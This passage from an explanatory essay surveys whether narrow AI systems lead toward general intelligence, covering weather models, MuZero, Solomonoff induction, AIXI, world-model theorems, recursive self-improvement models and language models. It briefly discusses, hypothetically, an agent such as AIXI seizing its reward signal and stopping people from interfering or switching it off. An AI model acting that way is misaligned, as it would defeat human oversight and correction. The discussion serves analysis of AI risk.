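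A weather model may also learn more about its domain than its training explicitly requires. Google trains one of its models on scores that treat each place and variable separately, so nothing in them directly requires wind and pressure to fit together. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest winds and lowest pressures in the model's cyclones were still related almost as closely as in ECMWF's analyses, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88. A network can therefore learn some of the structure behind the data by learning to predict it. In this case all of that structure concerns the atmosphere, and it gives the model no means of learning about anything else.

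### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Game-playing programs have a longer history, with larger changes in method. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching up to about 200 million positions a second. It judged each position using thousands of features, such as king safety, that engineers and chess masters had built in and adjusted.

Search of this kind fails in Go. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess but 3.9 billion in Go. Nobody knew how to write good rules for judging Go positions, either. DeepMind's AlphaGo reduced the search with a policy network, which predicted the move a strong player would choose, and a value network, which predicted who would win from a given position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree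 search* (Silver et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind first trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by having it play against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

AlphaZero (2017) used the same procedure to learn chess, shogi and Go, starting from random play with only the rules and no human games. MuZero (2019) learned a substitute for the rules, which let it play 57 Atari video games as well as the three board games.

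| System | Games | What people had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess | Rules, opening moves and a detailed way of judging positions |
| AlphaGo | Go | Rules and a large collection of human games |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | Rules |
| MuZero | Chess, shogi, Go, Atari games | The available actions and the score or result |

### What MuZero predicts and how it plans

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, explain that MuZero first converts what it observes, such as a board or the last few screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For any action it considers, it then predicts the next hidden state and the reward, which is the immediate gain in score. From each hidden state it also predicts a policy, meaning a probability for each possible next action, and a value,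 meaning the total future reward it expects. In symbols,

(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ) and (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ),

where s is the hidden state, a the action, r the reward, p the policy and v the value, and k counts the imagined steps. A weather model also predicts one state from another, but it must get every wind and temperature right. MuZero's hidden state does not have to look like the board or screen at all. It only has to contain whatever helps to predict reward, value and policy, so MuZero can ignore a moving background that has no effect on the score.

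Suppose MuZero can go left or right in a video game, and it counts a reward one step later as worth 90 percent of an immediate one. For left, it predicts a reward of 0 and a value of 10 afterwards, for a total of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. For right, it predicts a reward of 3 and a value of 5 afterwards, for a total of 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, so left scores higher. But when MuZero simulates one more step after going left, the best continuation has a reward of 0 and a value of only 6. The estimate for left drops to 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 ≈ 4.9, and right now scores higher. In board games, MuZero runs 800 such simulations before each move, mostly along sequences of moves that its policy and value estimates already rate highly.

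After a game, training adjusts the predicted rewards to match the actual scores, the predicted values to match the later results, and the policy to match the share of simulations that the search gave to each action. The search usually finds better moves than the policy would alone, so the policy improves and the next search starts from better guesses. This is a form of self-improvement limited to one game.

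Like the irrigation program, MuZero is an agent because it acts on its predictions. It plans far better than that program but poses none of the dangers Bostrom described, because its only actions are moves in a game and its predictions cover only that game. It cannot try to stop someone from switching it off if its hidden states represent neither the switch nor the person. The same method in a system with knowledge of the world and access to the internet would not have these limits.

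### Reusing the program and reusing the method

The claim that AlphaZero mastered three games refers to its training method, which was used to train a separate network from scratch for each game. The chess network could not play Go. MuZero also trained separately for each game. Reusing the trained program would mean applying the parameters learned in chess to Go. Aurora's developers attempted this kind of transfer from weather to pollution.

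Researchers have reused the method much more widely. DeepMind adapted MuZero to video compression and reported in 2022 that this reduced the data needed for a set of YouTube videos by about 4 percent on average. In 2024 the company combined AlphaZero's learning procedure with a language model in AlphaProof, which wrote proofs that a computer could check and solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof used AlphaZero's combination of search and learned predictions but none of its skill at chess or Go.

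Weather models have borrowed a great deal from language research but have so far contributed little to general AI. According to ECMWF, the central part of AIFS is a Transformer, a type of network that Google researchers invented in 2017 for translating between languages. Aurora's developers also say they took inspiration from general-purpose models in other fields. Weather models are already useful as components of more general systems, however. Google now supplies WeatherNext 3 forecasts to its Gemini assistant.

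### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have objected to calling any of these systems a step toward general intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he took up an argument by the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, which can be set out as follows:

1. AI researchers often treat an early success as the first step on a path that ends in general intelligence.
2. This assumes that the path continues to the end, with no obstacle that the same approach cannot overcome.
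3. An early success is not evidence for that assumption.
4. Therefore, an early success does not show that general intelligence is getting closer.

Dreyfus compared expecting narrow successes to lead to general intelligence with climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress toward the moon. Dreyfus thought the obstacle was common sense, especially the ability to recognise which of countless facts matter in a situation. He also made the stronger claim that there was no reason to think AI was making progress toward general intelligence, or even that a generally intelligent machine was possible.

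The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples of supposed first steps toward general intelligence include Deep Blue and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could perform many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. It had become much broader as its developers enlarged it. This counts against the idea that enlarging a predictor never makes it more general, though it doesn't show how far the process can go. Weather models and game programs provide no comparable example. Even Aurora, the broadest of them, needed more training for each new task.

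A different reply points to how quickly AlphaGo led to MuZero. In 2016, DeepMind's method needed human games and the rules of Go. Less than four years later, it needed neither and worked in dozens of games that have little in common with Go. If narrow successes never led to more general methods, we would expect each new game to require a new approach, as Go did after chess. Some early systems fall far short of general intelligence but work on a principle that more capable systems can use.

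This reply is right about the method, but the obstacle Dreyfus described remained in 2019. Every game MuZero plays has a fixed set of actions and a score, and the program can lose millions of times while it learns. Someone starting a business or advising a friend has to decide what counts as success and which facts are relevant, and usually gets only one attempt. MuZero became more general by needing less human help within games, which did not require solving this problem.

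The weather and game cases therefore support the fallacy argument's claim about evidence. Deep Blue's victory and AIFS's accuracy are almost no evidence of how near general intelligence is, because a system can reach the top of one domain without gaining any ability outside it. Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that even within a domain, skill may transfer only between situations that work in the same way. But the cases don't support Dreyfus's stronger claim that narrow work brings no progress at all, since AlphaGo's method later helped a language model prove theorems. A reduction in what people must supply for each new task is a better sign of such progress than a record score. By that measure, AlphaZero and MuZero were real advances, while Deep Blue was not.

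## The ideal predictor and the limits of self-improvement

AlphaZero and MuZero needed less human help with each new task than earlier game programs did. The limit of that progression would be a predictor that could find any pattern in any data without anybody designing a model for it. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff described one in the 1960s. Nobody can build it, but it shows how much perfect prediction could achieve and what else an intelligent machine would need.

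### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's predictor considers every computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far. It gives each of these programs a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. In symbols, the total weight of the data x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where p is a program that fits the data and |p| is its length. The probability of the next observation is the share of this weight that belongs to programs predicting it. Short programs describe simple patterns, so the predictor prefers simple explanations but never rules out a complicated one that fits.

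Suppose the data are 0101010101 and, for simplicity, that only three programs fit. One repeats "01" forever. It is 6 bits long, so its weight is 1/64, or 16/1,024. The other two print "01" five times and then switch, one to endless 0s and the other to endless 1s. Each is 10 bits long, because it has to specify when the pattern stops, so its weight is 1/1,024. The total weight is 18/1,024, and the two programs that print a 0 next account for 17/1,024 of it, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 94 percent. If a 1 arrives instead, only the program that switches to 1s still fits, and the predictor predicts 1s from then on.

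Solomonoff proved that this method works on any data that a computable process generates, even if nobody tells the predictor whether the data came from storms or chess games. The expected sum of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is 347. On average, the predictor would therefore be off by at least 10 percentage points about 35,000 times at most, even if the data never ended.

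No computer can carry out the method exactly. To find the weights, a computer would have to run every program and see which ones reproduce the data. Some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. A computer can approximate the total by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how much weight it has missed. The weights also depend on the programming language. A program that is 20 bits longer in one language than in another has about a millionth of the weight in the first language, but the choice of language matters little once there is plenty of data.

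### What AIXI adds

Solomonoff's predictor could estimate how a patient would respond to each of several drugs, but it would not prescribe one. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned the predictor into a theoretical agent, AIXI, by adding actions, rewards and planning.

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its candidate programs now take actions as input and print observations and rewards, and AIXI keeps those that reproduce its whole history. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

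Σ 2^(−|q|) × (rₖ + … + rₘ),

where q is a program that fits the history and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards that q predicts from now until the final step. The calculation assumes that AIXI will also make the best choice at every later step, given what it has observed by then.

Suppose two programs, 3 and 5 bits long, fit AIXI's history. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Both predict that the left lever on a machine always gives a reward of 1. The shorter program predicts that the right lever gives 0, while the longer one predicts that it gives 4. If AIXI has one pull remaining, it chooses left, because the right lever's expected reward is only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If it has two pulls, starting with the right lever has an expected reward of 0.2 × (4 + 4) + 0.8 × (0 + 1) = 2.4, since the result would show AIXI which lever to pull next. Pulling left twice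 gives only 2. AIXI therefore experiments when it has time to use what it learns, even though it has no separate rule for exploring.

Like AIXI, MuZero separates prediction from planning, but it is limited to games, while AIXI could learn any computable environment. In this theoretical case, the predictor is part of a general agent and accounts for much of its generality, unlike a crime forecaster in a police chief's planning software.

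AIXI also has the generality and agency that make Bostrom's argument apply. It could be rewarded for anything, including making paperclips. If it found a way to control its reward signal, it would have reason to do so and to stop people from interfering. The predictor inside AIXI has no rewards, so it has no such reason. Hutter's design also places AIXI's calculations outside the environment it models, so AIXI might damage its own hardware without foreseeing that this would end its rewards.

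### A measure of intelligence across all environments

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same ideas to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every computable environment, and simpler ones count for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by design.

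A simple example has only four environments, with descriptions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits and weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 4-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.06, while a generalist that earns 60 percent of the reward in all four scores 0.56. Describing the Earth's atmosphere would take far more than 4 bits. Even a 100-bit description would give it a weight below 1 in 10³⁰, so perfect weather forecasts would add almost nothing to a system's score. The forecaster would also need somebody to reward it for accuracy, and outputting a rainfall probability is not a useful action in most other environments.

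In the same example, an agent that was perfect in the 1-bit environment and useless elsewhere would score 0.5, nearly as much as the generalist. This weakness arises because the measure gives great weight to simple environments, and which environments are simple depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this makes the measure entirely subjective. A suitable language could give a specialist's environment a very short description, and so give the specialist a very high score. The measure also doesn't account for the time and computing power an agent uses, and a system that understood a great deal but never acted on it would score badly.

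Nobody can calculate the measure exactly either. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, complains that theories of this kind provide no criteria that an experiment could refute. He proposes twelve requirements for systems that learn to predict streams of ten-bit signals whose meaning they don't know. He considers these requirements necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. Nobody has yet reported a system that passes all the tests and was developed without knowledge of them.

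The Legg–Hutter measure is therefore not much use for ranking real systems. But it explains why great accuracy in one domain should count for little, if we have an independent reason for deciding which environments matter.

### Why capable agents need a predictive model

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a general agent must contain a predictor. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue against this view by proving mathematically that any agent able to reach a wide range of goals in an environment must have learned a predictive model of that environment.

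The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. Here, a world model is an estimate of those probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators. Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The proof assumes that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

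The central idea is that an observer can work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with a probability that the observer doesn't know. The observer asks the robot to press either a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. If the robot pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. If the true probability is 0.3, the door has a 38 percent chance of opening at most twice and a 65 percent chance of opening at most three times. A perfect agent would therefore press blue when k is 2 and red when k is 3. From this switch, the observer can calculate, without seeing the door, that the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.36.

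Longer goals reveal more. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3, n is 50 and δ is 0.04, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.094. If n is 1,000, the error is at most 0.029 even for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one. An agent that often fails at long tasks must still have learned a lot about its environment. But an agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need a model of its environment, because it may be impossible to work out any of the probabilities from its choices.

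Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumptions of the proof, but the researchers could still recover fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe.

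These results are good evidence that prediction is necessary for general intelligence, but "general" here refers only to many goals within one environment, which could be as small as the one with 20 states. An agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions and still be narrow by any ordinary standard.

The theorem implies that a general agent needs a good predictor, but not that a good predictor is enough. The agent must also be able to plan, and making its predictor more accurate doesn't give it that ability. A program that knows only the rules of chess can predict exactly what the board will look like after any move, but it plays badly because it can't find a good sequence of moves among the enormous number of possible ones. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn a good world model and still fail because it plans badly, but they point out that an accurate model can,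 in principle, be used to find a good plan for any well-defined goal. AIXI does this with unlimited computing power, whereas a real system needs shortcuts such as MuZero's value estimates.

### Benthall's limits on prediction

If general agents depend on prediction, anything that limits prediction might also limit how far they can improve themselves. This is the basis of Benthall's 2017 argument against an intelligence explosion. He represents a predictor by Bayes' rule,

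P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D),

where H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive. Benthall identifies four ways in which such a system could make better predictions.

| Factor | What would improve it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Calculating Bayes' rule more exactly | A perfect calculation |
| Speed | Faster algorithms | The available hardware |
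| Prior | Better starting probabilities | Reasoning alone cannot improve them |
| Data | More informative observations | No fixed limit, but the system has to get them from the outside world |

Benthall concludes that a system cannot improve its predictions much just by rewriting itself. It eventually needs better hardware or more data, and both depend on its surroundings. He therefore suggests that regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more for the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

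Solomonoff's predictor calculates perfectly and instantly, and its prior covers every computable pattern, so only new data could improve its predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50 or 60 percent of the time, and a reasoner starts by considering the two equally likely. If the true figure is 60 percent, even a perfect reasoner will typically need about 230 tosses to become 99 percent sure.

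Benthall doesn't show how close existing systems are to the limits on accuracy and speed, so a system could still improve greatly before reaching them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Benthall's claim about the prior is true mainly by definition. He counts anything a system learns as data, so whatever is left in the prior cannot come from learning. But a system could study which network designs learn fastest and build a successor with one of those designs. The successor would start with better assumptions, even if the original system had to run experiments to find them. AlphaZero produced its own data by playing against itself. This works well where a computer can apply the rules, as in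 games and much of mathematics, but it can't replace a clinical trial. Benthall's limits are real, but their effect on a system depends on its domain and the resources it can obtain. He says his argument is not decisive.

### When recalcitrance rises with intelligence

Benthall supports his case with a version of Bostrom's growth model in which improvement gets harder as intelligence increases. If the effort is aI + b and the recalcitrance is cI + d, then

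dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d).

When I is very large, b and d hardly matter and the rate is close to a/c. Intelligence then grows almost linearly, by about the same amount each month. In both invented cases, a is 1 and c is 5, so the rate approaches 0.2 a month.

| Intelligence | Monthly growth with b = 1, d = 20 | Monthly growth with b = 10, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 1.100 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.364 |
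| 100 | 0.194 | 0.218 |
| 1,000 | 0.199 | 0.202 |

The rate rises toward its limit only if ad is greater than bc, and falls toward it if ad is smaller. Benthall writes that the rate approaches the limit from below whenever all four parameters are positive, but the case with b = 10 is a counterexample. When outside researchers contribute a lot at the start, growth is fastest at the beginning. With b = 1, the rate more than doubles before it levels off, so someone who saw only the early part might mistake it for the start of an explosion.

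Since Bostrom did expect diminishing returns on other paths, the two really disagree only about AI, where Bostrom thought recalcitrance might fall.

This disagreement greatly affects how fast intelligence is predicted to grow. In a more general version of the model, effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance is proportional to I^r, so dI/dt is proportional to I^(1 − r). Growth is linear if r is 1 and exponential if r is 0. If r is 0.5, intelligence grows roughly with the square of time, which is faster than linear but much slower than exponential. If r is negative, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if dI/dt = I²/10 and I starts at 1, it becomes infinite after ten months. No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, so the equation would have to fail before then. Benthall gives reasons for expecting r to be positive, but he doesn't estimate it.

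### Evidence from AI research in 2026

AI companies now use their models to help develop new ones, so researchers can begin to estimate how strong this feedback is. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, and none of the work was at AL5.

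This is a large change in six months, but the index has weaknesses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported, partly because a staff survey was small and its questions were imprecise. METR added that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

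The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure the speed of progress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. If writing and reviewing code each take half of a project's time, AI that writes code instantly only doubles the project's speed unless review also gets faster.

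Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the whole feedback loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If each point makes AI research about 15 percent more productive, research effort roughly doubles, which is enough to double efficiency again. Progress could then accelerate without more staff or computing power. If each point adds less than 15 percent, the feedback still helps but can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

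The actual figure appears to be lower. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

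However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If productivity had risen by only 50 percent over the first 12 points and the rest of the fourfold gain had come with the last four, each of those four points would have added more than 25 percent, well above the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

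Some of their other evidence supports Benthall's emphasis on hardware and data. Better algorithms have often needed more computing power to be useful, and local opposition helped cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, but other researchers think better algorithms mainly help models learn more from the data they have.

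Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a modern version of Benthall's comparison between feedback and rising difficulty:

R = χa / σ.

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and other delays, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose one unit of improvement could raise productivity by 30 percent but makes further progress 20 percent harder. If half the gain survives, R is 0.75 and the improvement's effect fades. If faster code review lets 80 percent survive, R is 1.2 and each gain leads to a larger one.

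Burtsev emphasises that fast progress is not evidence that R is above 1, since a company can also speed up by spending more. Conversely, an R slightly above 1 may have little visible effect at first. The time needed to develop each new model limits the speed of amplification. If R is 1.2 and a new model takes six months, a small gain needs almost two years to double, however much research the company does in the meantime. As researchers use up the discoveries available to their current approach, σ rises and can bring R back below 1, which would end the acceleration unless somebody found a new approach.

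It's also uncertain whether faster AI research would produce general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the narrow ones. A computer can quickly check whether a change makes a program run faster, but not whether a business strategy is wise or a lesson has helped a child. AI might therefore become very good at improving algorithms while progressing slowly at work that is harder to measure. Bostrom's growth model also leaves open whether improvements in algorithms would lead to broad capabilities.

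Narrow progress could still lead to broad abilities, even if nobody planned it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an advanced narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores might produce a method for learning from very few examples and continuing to learn after release. Other systems could use that method to become much more general, so the narrow system would be a pathway to general intelligence without becoming general itself.

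## Language models trained to predict the next word

Training on next-word prediction has produced broader abilities than training on any other narrow task. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), says this breadth separates language models from AlphaGo and every earlier landmark in AI.

### The objective

The probability that a language model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it:

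P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For example, a model might give these probabilities to the words of "The cat chased the mouse", counting each word as one token:

| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| cat | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| chased | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| mouse | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The product, 0.000001, is the probability the model gives this sentence. The loss for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the average, 2.76, is the cross-entropy loss. If training raises the probability of "mouse" to 0.4, the sentence becomes twice as probable and the average loss falls to 2.62. Reducing the loss is therefore equivalent to making the training text more probable.

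Nobody has to label the data, because the next word in the text is always the right answer. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### What a lower loss rewards

People write about nearly everything they do, so a model needs many kinds of knowledge to predict text well. After "The keys to the cabinet", grammar makes "are" more likely than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Completing "The capital of Australia is" requires knowing a fact, and a model that had learned only which city people mention most often with Australia might predict Sydney instead of Canberra.

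A model can predict some text better if it can calculate. Suppose a web page contains "347 + 285 =" and the answer is a single token. A model that has learned only to expect a three-digit number, and gives all 900 the same probability, has a loss of 6.80. A model that can add might give 632 a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. There are 810,000 addition problems with two three-digit numbers, and far more with longer numbers, so memorising every answer soon becomes impractical.

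Understanding what people believe helps a model predict the next word in a story. If Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them to a shelf while she is out, the best prediction is that Anna will look in the drawer, but a model that tracked only where the keys were would predict the shelf.

The blog post *Building AGI Using Language Models* argues that chess contains information only about a board, while language contains information about the whole world. It adds that the training objective gives much more weight to patterns found throughout a text, such as grammar, than to rarely used skills. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by only 0.00007. A slight improvement in grammar that lowered the loss on every token by 0.01 would reduce the average about 150 times as much. This gives some reason to expect models to learn grammar early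 and rarer skills only with more training or greater size.

Predicting people's writing also means predicting their mistakes. If most websites repeat a myth about medicine, a good predictor gives the myth a high probability. But the task can require more than human ability, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2023. Someone can multiply 83 by 97 and write "8,051 = 83 × 97". To predict the end of that line from its beginning, a model has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying them.

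### From GPT-2 to scaling laws

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 40 gigabytes of web text. When researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article, the model wrote a summary, though often a poor one, even though nobody had trained it to summarise. People on the web often write a short summary after that abbreviation, so a summary is the most likely continuation.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and made "few-shot learning" well known. A user might write "sea → mer, dog → chien, house →", and the model would continue with "maison". The examples are part of the input and do not change the model's parameters. OpenAI reported that, with examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem and 80 percent of the three-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit problems right.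 The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so memorised answers cannot explain most of the result.

Gwern's *scaling hypothesis* lists other tasks GPT-3 could do from examples alone, including translation, unscrambling anagrams and completing analogies from American college entrance tests. Gwern suggests that training on varied text taught the model how to learn.

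Prediction is closely related to compression, because a good predictor can be used to store likely text in few bits. If a model gives "The cat chased the mouse" a probability of one in a million, the sentence can be stored in about 20 bits, instead of 192 at 8 bits per character. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested how well Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, could compress other kinds of data. Chinchilla compressed image patches to 43 percent of their original size, compared with 59 percent for the standard format PNG, and speech recordings to 16 percent, compared with 30 percent for FLAC. These figures exclude the size of Chinchilla itself, which is too large to be a practical compressor. The results show that a model can pick up patterns in images and sound from its input, without further training on either.

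Researchers also found that the loss falls predictably as models grow. DeepMind's Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of about 1.94. With ten times as much of both, which takes about a hundred times the computing power, the predicted loss is 1.81. In other words, the model goes from being about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens to someone choosing among six. The constant 1.69 stands for the uncertainty that would remain however large the model became, though a later re-analysis of the same data gave somewhat different constants.

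Scaling laws made it reasonable for companies to spend far more on larger models, but these laws predict a model's loss, not what it will be able to do. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 could reflect a new ability to debug software or only better guesses about punctuation.

### Is language "AGI-complete"?

Language models train on one specific task, as chess engines do. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the language models' task makes them broad because it demands considerable knowledge of the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it brings a much broader capacity. According to MIT's Poggio Lab, his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* argues that intelligence is prediction, in both living things and computers.

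The claim that next-word prediction leads to general intelligence can mean two things. One is that a system could predict text perfectly only if it had general intelligence, or something equivalent. This is plausible, since text includes proofs, diagnoses and negotiations, and it resembles the older view, which Bostrom reported, that understanding language is as hard as building a generally intelligent machine. The other is that training real models on text will produce general intelligence. This doesn't follow from the first, because real models are far from perfect predictors and may improve their predictions in ways that don't require much understanding.

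In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed only that models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models had many flaws, including inventing citations and court cases.

Some people who lose the ability to use words after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, which shows that people can reason without language. Agüera y Arcas accepts that language is a separate faculty in people, but says language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. His claim depends on whether a system could master language without being able to reason, and the evidence from these patients does not settle that question.

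Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet. He expects it to be more compact than a person and to have read less, yet to learn and reason much better. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 4,000 years to read at eight hours a day. This counts against language models if general intelligence means learning efficiently, but it matters less if the question is how many tasks a trained model can do. Few-shot learning shows that a trained model can pick up some tasks from a handful of examples.

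Goertzel objected in 2023 that language models could do only the kinds of task people had already put online. After using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This later complaint is more about originality than breadth, since a program that can do whatever an experienced AI researcher asks of it already has a very wide range.

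In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still considered them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his main arguments is that errors build up as a model writes. If each token had a 1 percent chance of spoiling an answer beyond repair, fewer than 1 percent of 500-token answers would be correct. Models often give correct answers of that length, so the real chance must be much lower, partly because a model can correct a mistake later in its answer. His other main argument is that text leaves out most of what children learn by watching and handling things. He still wants machines to learn by prediction, but by predicting how the physical world changes instead of relying mainly on text.

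In a June 2025 essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models fail to build reliable models of the world, noting that they can state the rules of chess but still make illegal moves. Erik Larson's *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (2025), published in the Discovery Institute's Mind Matters, calls language models "wide" instead of general. Larson argues that engineers make any problem narrow when they turn it into something a computer can process. But a sequence of tokens, unlike a chessboard, can represent anything people can write down, so this narrowing limits a language model very little. Larson also took the disappointing reception of GPT-5 as evidence that scaling had reached its limits, but much stronger models released since then have weakened that argument.

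The objection about world models is the easiest to test. If a model can predict well without learning how the world that produced its data works, a lower loss might not lead to the understanding that Agüera y Arcas expects.

### The Othello experiments

Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves doesn't include each disc's current colour, so anyone using the list to find the legal moves has to work out the colours first.

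In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on the moves from 20 million random games of Othello. Its only tokens were the 60 possible moves, and it received no rules or picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, down from 93 percent before. They then trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time, so it could not simply have memorised games.

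To test whether the model represented the state of the board, the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. Their best probes misidentified the contents of a square 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

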